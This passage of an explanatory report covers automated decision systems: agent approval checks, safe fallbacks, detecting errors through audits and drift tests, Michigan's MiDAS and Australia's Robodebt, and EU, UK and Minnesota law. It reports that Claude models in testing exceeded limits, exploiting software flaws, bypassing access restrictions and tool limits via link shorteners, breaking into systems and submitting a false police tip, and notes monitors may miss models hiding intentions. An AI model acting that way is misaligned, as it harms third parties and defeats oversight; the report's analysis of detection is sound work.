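In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

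*Shall We Approve?* (2026) addresses a different weakness, where the user requested the command but could not see everything it would do. In one case, Anthropic's check allowed a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's safeguard first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, almost the same as without the report, and the average cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

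Both companies also stop an agent whose actions are repeatedly blocked. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system goes back to asking the user for approval, and if no user is available, it ends the process. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's check does not guarantee security. It examines only actions that leave the sandbox, and they recommend separate monitoring for models that might hide their intentions.

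### When stopping does harm

Stopping is the natural fallback for software that edits files, but a stopped car can block a road. During the San Francisco blackout, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others held up public transport. Many robotaxis pull over if they lose contact with their remote staff, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Markey's office notes that this depends on the car being able to get off the road without help.

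A payment system can also have a harmful fallback. Suppose a company handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. As in the earlier examples, a missed fraud costs 100 euros and a wrongly blocked payment costs 10. Its fraud filter develops the fault described above and wrongly blocks 35 payments a minute, but it still catches the fraud.

| What the company does | Approximate cost per minute |
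|---|---|
| Leaves the faulty filter on | €350 |
| Turns it off and lets every payment through | €70 |
| Turns it off and blocks every payment | €6,900 |

Blocking everything costs about 20 times as much as the fault, even though it sounds cautious. Letting everything through is cheapest for a short time, but it would cost more than leaving the faulty filter on if criminals noticed and fraud rose more than fivefold. The company should therefore choose its fallback before a fault occurs and decide how long it can safely use it.

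It can be better to stop only the part that has gone wrong. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The cars could still use city streets. Waymo must show the state that it has corrected the problem before its cars can return to the freeways.

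A day after news of the ban, Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service because cars were getting stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The pause prevented new trips but did not move the cars already blocking junctions.

Some actions cannot be undone. When Knight stopped its software, it still owned billions of dollars of shares it did not want. If an agent publishes a password, nearly all of the harm may result from the first second of exposure, and stopping the agent a minute later does not make the password secret again. A faster response cannot solve this problem, so the protection has to be in place before the action.

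Anthropic's check, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode. The check also looks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it. Organisations can also make actions reversible for a while by keeping backups, moving deleted files to a holding area for 30 days, or delaying large transfers for an hour so that someone can cancel them.

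## Finding errors after the decisions have taken effect

Keeping deleted files for 30 days helps only if someone notices within that time that the system deleted the wrong ones. When nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, the organisation has to learn of mistakes afterwards, from its own checks, the people affected or an outsider. Until it does, the same fault can keep producing wrong decisions.

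### What a record has to contain

Suppose a cardholder complains that her bank declined a payment in March. The bank can't explain the decision from a log entry that reads only "declined". It also needs the data as the filter received them, the score, the time of the decision, the software version and the threshold in force. It can then run the payment through the same version and check whether the score matches. If the payment scored 0.093 and the record omits the threshold, nobody can tell whether the filter misjudged the payment or an engineer had lowered the threshold the night before.

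The record should also show whether the notice reached the customer, whether staff changed the decision, and what the right answer turned out to be. That answer often comes late and from someone else, as a specialist's findings do after an eye screening.

Rerunning a decision works less well for AI agents, because a language model may respond differently to the same input and the websites the agent visited may have changed. The organisation therefore needs a full transcript of what the agent read and did.

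Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That is probably long enough for a disputed card payment, but some errors take far longer to discover. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Kristen Mendyk alleged that she received unemployment benefits in 2009 and learned only in November 2016 that the state had accused her of fraud.

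Even with a perfect record, a reviewer can reproduce a decision without learning whether it was right. If the software got a weekly wage wrong by dividing a quarterly total, running it again gives the same wrong wage. Such errors are easier to find if the record marks which figures somebody reported and which the software calculated.

### Auditing 50 decisions out of 20,000

In a random audit, reviewers check a sample of finished decisions. Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a day and gets 0.2% of them wrong, which is 40 a day. Reviewers check 50 at random. The chance that they see at least one error that day is:

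1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 ≈ 9.5%

At that rate, the reviewers need about seven days to have a 50% chance of seeing a wrong decision, and by then about 280 wrong decisions have taken effect. A 95% chance takes about 30 days, by which time about 1,200 have taken effect. If the reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, a 50% chance of recognising one takes two weeks.

One error is also weak evidence that the system has become worse. In 30 days the reviewers check 1,500 decisions and should find about three errors. If the error rate doubled, they should find about six, but even if it stayed the same, they would find six or more in about 8% of months by chance.

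The reviewers can find more errors by checking a larger share of the risky cases. Suppose 1,000 of the day's decisions have scores close to the threshold, and these contain 20 of the 40 errors. The other 19,000 have scores far from the threshold and contain the other 20 errors. The reviewers now take 40 of their 50 cases from the borderline group.

| Cases checked each day | Chance of seeing any error that day | Time to an even chance of seeing a confident error |
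|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 9.5% | 14 days |
| 40 borderline and 10 others | 56% | 66 days |

The reviewers will probably find an error in the new sample on the first day. Errors that the system makes with high confidence will take much longer to find, and about 1,320 of them will have taken effect before the reviewers have an even chance of seeing one. If the reviewers stopped checking the ten ordinary cases, they would never see any of these errors.

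Risk-based sampling also distorts the estimated error rate unless the organisation corrects for it. On average, 1.6% of the 50 sampled decisions would be wrong, eight times the true rate. To recover the true rate, the auditors have to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all decisions: 5% × 2% + 95% × 0.105% ≈ 0.2%.

Neither kind of audit is likely to find a very rare error in time, however serious it is. An audit also can't find an error that the reviewers share. If the system applies an unlawful rule and the reviewers check only whether it applied the rule correctly, every decision will pass.

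### Tests for drift

Drift tests look for changes in the system's inputs or outputs, so they can cover all 20,000 decisions without anyone knowing which ones were right. One measure that lenders use is the population stability index. It compares the share of cases in each category now with the share at release, and adds up:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here is the calculation for a fraud filter, using its three possible actions as the categories.

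| Action | Share at release | Share this week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 90% | 85% | 0.0029 |
| Refer | 8% | 10% | 0.0045 |
| Block | 2% | 5% | 0.0275 |

The total is about 0.035, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. Yet the filter now blocks 1,000 payments a day instead of 400. A bank that relied on the index alone would miss the increase, so it should also set an alarm on the share of payments blocked.

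A drift test can't find an error present from the first day, because nothing has changed. It can also miss a change in how the inputs relate to fraud. If criminals learn to imitate ordinary shopping, the payments and their scores may look the same as before while more of them are fraudulent. To detect that, the bank has to compare scores with confirmed fraud, which cardholders may take weeks to report. The bank may never find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, since a payment that didn't go through produces no fraud report.

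### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal errors much faster than audits. If each of the day's 40 errors hurts somebody and one person in 20 complains, the organisation hears about two errors a day, whereas the random audit finds about one every ten days. However, people complain only about errors they notice and dislike, such as the failure of a genuine payment. A patient whom eye-screening software wrongly clears does not immediately know about the error, and someone who receives a benefit by mistake has little reason to report it.

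The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. Fewer complaints may mean that the system has improved, or that people have stopped trying to get through by phone. The share of complaints that are justified is more informative, provided someone independent of the original decision examines them.

Incident reports describe single events that staff, users or outsiders consider serious, including near misses. They work well for rare, grave errors that a sample of 50 will almost certainly miss. They work poorly for small errors spread over thousands of people, since no single case looks like an incident. Someone also has to recognise what has happened before they can report it. The AI Act will usually give providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident, but that period starts only when the provider becomes aware of it.

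### Michigan's fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. MiDAS ran largely on fixed rules, which *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes as "logic trees". Much of it may therefore fall outside the EU's definition of AI, but it made many decisions without human intervention, and the failure to catch its errors didn't depend on how the software worked.

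MiDAS compared claimants' statements with their employers' records. When it had only a quarterly wage total, it spread the money evenly over the quarter. For example, a claimant might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the other eight weeks. MiDAS would assign $500 to every week, so the claimant would appear to have hidden $4,000.

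According to the complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain the suspicion. Some answers, or failing to reply within ten days, automatically led to a finding of fraud. Because MiDAS looked back six years, some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, often $10,000 to $50,000 in total.

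The scale is clearest from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency was re-examining about 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The computer had decided more than 20,000 of them alone, and staff had played some part in roughly 28,000. (The complaint says that MiDAS made all the fraud decisions in this period.)

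| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share in which the fraud finding did not stand |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | over 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The first row comes from the complaint, which credits the finding to the state's Auditor General. Associated Press (2017) attributes the 93% to a review of fraud cases made public in December 2016. The lower figure in the second row may mean that staff caught some of the errors, or the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were unsupported.

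Wage averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals in the second group. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. A reversal therefore means that the agency couldn't support its accusation, and some of these claimants may have broken the rules. In another 7.5% of the reversals, the agency had received the relevant information after making its decision and hadn't gone back to consider it.

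Because 93% of MiDAS's automatic decisions were wrong, an auditor who checked one at random would very probably have found a mistake, as long as the auditor asked whether the person had committed fraud rather than whether MiDAS had followed its rules. Yet the automatic decisions continued for 22 months.

The warnings came from inside the agency and from claimants. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Claimants were also appealing, and the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started.

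The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that she knew of no real problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". She had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September a US Department of Labor official warned her that an automated system is not allowed to make such decisions. She disputed this, and the department formally found a violation in November.

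Correcting past decisions took much longer than stopping new ones. After the 93% figure became public, Congressman Sander Levin called on the state to re-examine every fraud finding (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency expected to finish its review in July 2017, almost two years after the shutdown. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automatic accusations (Carr, 2024).

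### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a very similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, the popular name for a government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits that started in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It was also an automated system built largely on fixed rules. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply evidence to explain why, the system could raise a debt based on the average.

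An average over a year can be even more misleading than one over a quarter. A student who earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December and then claimed benefits until June would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the claim. To disprove this, the student might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's 93%, because the legal fault lay in its assumption that average income is evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The law set benefits by the fortnight, so a debt that rested only on averaging had no legal basis, even if the person had received too much. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million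 of it from some 381,000.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. In late 2016, people who had received debt notices began to complain in large numbers. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about the ruling. The national ombudsman investigated the complaints and reported in April 2017 without settling whether the scheme was legal.

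The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after the tribunal's ruling and days before it conceded in a Federal Court case that one such debt was invalid. It announced refunds in May 2020. Thousands of people had already complained, but the agency treated each complaint as a dispute about one person's income. Correcting that person's debt left the rule in place for everyone else, so more complaints would hardly have helped.

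### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a different kind of detection failure. It covers actions that versions of Anthropic's model Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

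The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page didn't describe a suspect. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

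Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Almost all of the delay was therefore in detection. The police had held the tip in their records since July but learned what it was only when Anthropic contacted them, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to say whether the next false tip would be too.

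Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins to outside computer systems it disclosed in July and September. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic concluded from the transcript of the police tip case that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

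The police agreed that the damage was limited and found no sign of a breach. But they said this did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as someone who knew about a homicide. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Both assessments are reasonable. This tip led to little harm, but a convincing false tip that did reach detectives could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, and nobody would have known to correct it for 72 days.

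Anthropic ended the testing process responsible for the unintended actions and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Search Engine Journal also reports that new safeguards blocked every disclosed case in tests. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards would block actions nobody has discovered yet. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, US officials said on the day of the report that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

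A search through complete logs can still miss break-ins, as happened in the company's earlier investigation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It found a fourth break-in there in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

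Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The fourth had happened in January but went unnoticed for seven months, even though its transcript was there the whole time. A search for break-ins is also unlikely to flag a public web form that anyone may fill in. The findings of a log review depend on which logs the organisation includes and what it tells the reviewer to look for.

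### People who did not know that a machine had acted

In Philadelphia, the police could not tell from the tip that software had written it, because the optional name and contact fields were blank. In Michigan, Patti Jo Cahoo said she learned of a 2014 fraud finding only in 2015, when she applied for benefits again and the agency refused her. Khadija Cole said she first found out from a letter demanding $29,000. Australians who received debt notices often couldn't tell that the income figure was an average. In each case the organisation running the system had the information needed to find the error, but detecting it could fall to people who didn't know that a machine had acted.

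The two welfare systems made this worse by treating a failure to reply as an answer. MiDAS did not distinguish between claimants who never saw the questionnaire and those who had no defence, and both became fraud cases. If an agency counts how many people fail to reply and phones a random sample of them, it can find out within days whether its notices are arriving. Even people who tried to contact the Michigan agency often got no response. The plaintiffs say the Auditor General found that it left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered.

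Telling people why the system decided against them also makes their complaints more useful. FOX 17 (2016) reported that a state audit in April 2016 found that Michigan's agency needed to explain its accusations better. Someone accused of fraud without an explanation can do little more than deny it. If the agency had written "we assumed that you earned $500 in each of these weeks", many claimants could have spotted the error at once, and staff who read the same reply from a hundred people would have had good reason to suspect the rule.

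Explanations don't help third parties who don't receive a letter, such as the police department. An agent that fills in forms on other people's websites could state that it is an AI system and give a contact address, so that the recipient can report a problem the same day. This wouldn't work for an agent that ignores its instructions. Some websites would also reject the form, which would have been the better outcome for a test that invents tasks on random web pages.

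## Rights of the people affected and liability for harm

People wrongly refused a loan by a machine will usually want a new decision, while those injured by a machine's mistake will also want compensation. EU law mostly handles these remedies separately. Data protection law lets people challenge automated decisions, and product liability law compensates people injured by defective products, which will soon clearly include software.

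### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. One declined card payment is probably too minor to count in most cases, but closing the account may be significant enough.

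The word "right" suggests that people have to object first. The EU's Court of Justice, however, treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes it as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision automatically only if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
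- an EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The person can use these rights after the decision has taken effect, so an unattended system can be lawful if somebody is available to reconsider its decisions, which means doing more than rerunning the same software on the same data.

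A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human was involved. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and companies must not invent a human role to escape the ban. Uber, for example, deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers took the company to court in Amsterdam. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that for three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

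### When a score is the decision

Many companies buy a score from another organisation and make the decision themselves. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It supplied a poor score for a woman whose loan application then failed, and she asked the agency for her data and an explanation. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

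The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

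This differs from the test of whether a human is in the loop. A loan officer who has to sign each refusal is in the loop, but under *SCHUFA* the score can still be a solely automated decision if the officer almost always follows it. Baum and Laux accept that their causal test does not settle what counts as a decision under Article 22.

The court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but this is much less clear for a bank that refuses 60% of them after looking at their income and savings.

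The judgment could also affect tools that rank CVs, if recruiters never open the lowest-ranked applications. SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, but a software vendor often processes applicants' data on an employer's behalf. In that case, the employer rather than the vendor would usually have to justify the automated decision.

### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

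The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. One acceptable method might be to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 560 and an applicant gets 540. A useful explanation might be that two late phone bills lowered her score from 580 to 540. If she actually paid both bills on time, she now knows what to dispute.

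This right depends on people asking, so it does little for those who don't know that a machine has made a decision about them.

A company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

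### Has reform changed Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR was still unchanged in early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part of the package is now law, but the GDPR part is not.

The main dispute is over when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. At present, a company's claim of necessity can be weaker if a human could have decided equally well. Under the Commission's proposal, the company could claim necessity even in that case. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, this would have strengthened Uber's position. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that automation could become legally justified simply because a company's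 business model depends on it.

The Commission argues that companies need greater legal certainty. This argument has some merit, since a lender that approves small loans within seconds cannot easily tell whether a slower human service counts as an equally good alternative. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but it would shift most of the protection to after the decision, when the person already has to manage without the loan or the job.

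The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has been more cautious. The campaign group EDRi reported in March that the Council's first draft seemed to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A revised draft from May again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

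### Can an unattended system comply with Article 14?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The requirement will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, watch for automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. How much oversight is needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

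Baum and Laux think an overseer supervises a process from outside, so oversight does not require anyone to approve each decision. An unattended system could therefore comply if a well-prepared person monitors it and can intervene. By contrast, they note that legal writers often equate human oversight with a human presence in the decision chain. On that reading, an unattended system would struggle to comply.

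The text of the EU AI Act mostly supports the view that not every high-risk decision requires human approval. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers would have had little need for this rule if every high-risk decision already required approval.

However, the overseer must also be able to "override or reverse" an output, a requirement that is harder to meet for some unattended decisions. A supervisor can reopen a refused loan application the next morning, but if software gives an emergency call a low priority and the ambulance arrives too late, nobody can reverse the result. The Act requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it does not clearly prohibit such a system, but the provider would find it harder to show that oversight is effective.

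Here is how the two articles would probably apply to a system that refuses loans to individuals.

| Arrangement | Solely automated under Article 22? | Effectively overseen under Article 14? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitors the system | Yes, so the lender needs an exception | No |
| A trained supervisor monitors refusals and can stop or reverse them | Yes, so the lender needs an exception | Probably |
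| A clerk signs every refusal without reading the file | Probably yes | No |
| A loan officer examines each application and often departs from the score | No | Probably, if someone can also monitor and stop the system |

The second arrangement can be lawful only if it passes both tests. Good supervision under Article 14 does not give the lender an exception under Article 22, and the borrower's consent does not replace supervision.

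Baum and Laux also object that, under Article 22, only the presence of a human seems to matter. That is a fair criticism of the article's wording, although regulators and the court in the Uber case look for meaningful involvement. Article 14 also has a weakness, because "effectively" has no fixed measure. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when a system is safe enough. A lender with one supervisor for 10,000 decisions a day could claim to comply, and a regulator would have to show why one supervisor is too few.

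### Why nominal review pays

A rule that protects people only from solely automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a human who does very little. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a day. A clerk who spends five seconds approving each refusal needs about 83 minutes a day. Examining each application for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or about 21 full-time employees. If a court accepted the five-second approvals as human involvement, the lender could use them to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

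Wilson and colleagues describe a similar incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could benefit from saying its system had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. They also write that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. That claim is too broad, because anyone can ask for a copy of their data, whether a person or a system made the decision. The part of the right of access linked to Article 22 is the right to information about the system's logic.

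Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by covering decisions that software influences as well as those it makes alone. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps such as Uber, requires human review of decisions "taken or supported by" automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under this wording, a company gains nothing by adding a clerk who signs everything. But the wording also covers more decisions, and if the company doesn't hire enough reviewers, the reviews themselves may become nominal.

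Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human makes the final decision. Because this right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### The UK and Minnesota

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules that came into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make most significant decisions automatically without qualifying for one of the EU's three exceptions. It still needs a lawful reason to process the data, and the old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

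In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the outcome. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone should not be enough to avoid these duties. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could clarify the rule or create loopholes. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to complain about how they use personal data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

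The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and state laws differ widely. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, is one of the more detailed. It covers profiling used in decisions about matters such as housing, insurance, education and health care. A person can ask why the profiling led to the decision and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different result. They can also check the data and, if the decision relied on inaccurate data, have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

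| | EU | UK | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant automated decisions | Banned unless an exception applies | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, but people can opt out of the profiling behind them |
| Explanation | Information about the logic, on request | Information about the decision | Reasons for the decision, on request |
| Human review | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes, on request | No general right |
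| Who can take the organisation to court | The person affected | The person affected | The state attorney general |

Minnesota law lets people question a decision even if a human took part in it, so adding a nominal reviewer does not remove the right. The explanations it requires are also closer to what a refused applicant needs than a general account of the software. But the law excludes many banks and does not cover people acting as employees or job applicants, so it would not help in two of the most common kinds of dispute. A separate federal law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons.

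People in Minnesota also can't sue under the Act if a company ignores them. They have to persuade the attorney general to act, which is much more likely when a fault affects thousands of people than when it affects one.

### Software as a product

People injured by an AI system may need compensation as well as a new decision. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

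The directive will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products will stay under the previous rules. It will apply whether or not a system is high-risk, unlike most of the AI Act's duties.

A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. The court can also find a product defective because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary security update.

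One wrong output does not prove that a system is defective. IDx-DR missed about 13% of patients with diabetic eye disease in its main trial, and its maker published that figure. A patient whose disease it missed would probably need to show something more, such as a much higher miss rate with the clinic's approved camera or a fault in the image-quality check.

This could be very hard to prove from outside the company, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective. It must make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claim is still excessively difficult to prove because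 of the technology's complexity, the claimant only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a person wrongly refused a loan has no claim under it. If Michigan's system had been used in the EU, most of the people it wrongly accused of fraud would have no claim under the directive either. They might get compensation under the GDPR, but only if they could show that the organisation broke data protection law and that this harmed them. A decision can be wrong without being unlawful, so some people will still have no clear route to compensation.

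### An injured patient in Utah

Doctronic, the AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah, shows how hard it can be to determine who must pay for harm. Suppose the pilot has reached its second phase, in which physicians check renewals after they have gone out. The AI renews a woman's chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower potassium. It did not have her recent blood test, which showed that her potassium was already dangerously low. Two days later, a physician reviews the renewal using the same information and agrees with it. The woman then collapses, and her hospital bill is $30,000.

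She would naturally start with Doctronic, which both developed and deployed the system. In its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic also denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, which a malpractice claim normally requires. It limited damages for each claim to 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At 4 dollars a renewal, her fees would be far below 200 dollars, so she could recover at most 200 dollars, less than 1% of her bill.

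In May 2026 the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and the statement that AI renewals create no doctor–patient relationship, and lifting the damages limit for claims about renewal decisions. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement that would expose a physician to malpractice claims. This is the right principle, because a company that offers to replace a physician's decision should be at least as responsible for it as the physician would be. But the proposals do not mention the clause that requires patients to go to individual arbitration instead of court.

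In an August article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still describe terms that limit damages, require arbitration and deny a physician–patient relationship. They also report that the state's agreement relieves Doctronic of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request. That could leave the woman without evidence she needs, such as her answers to the AI's questions.

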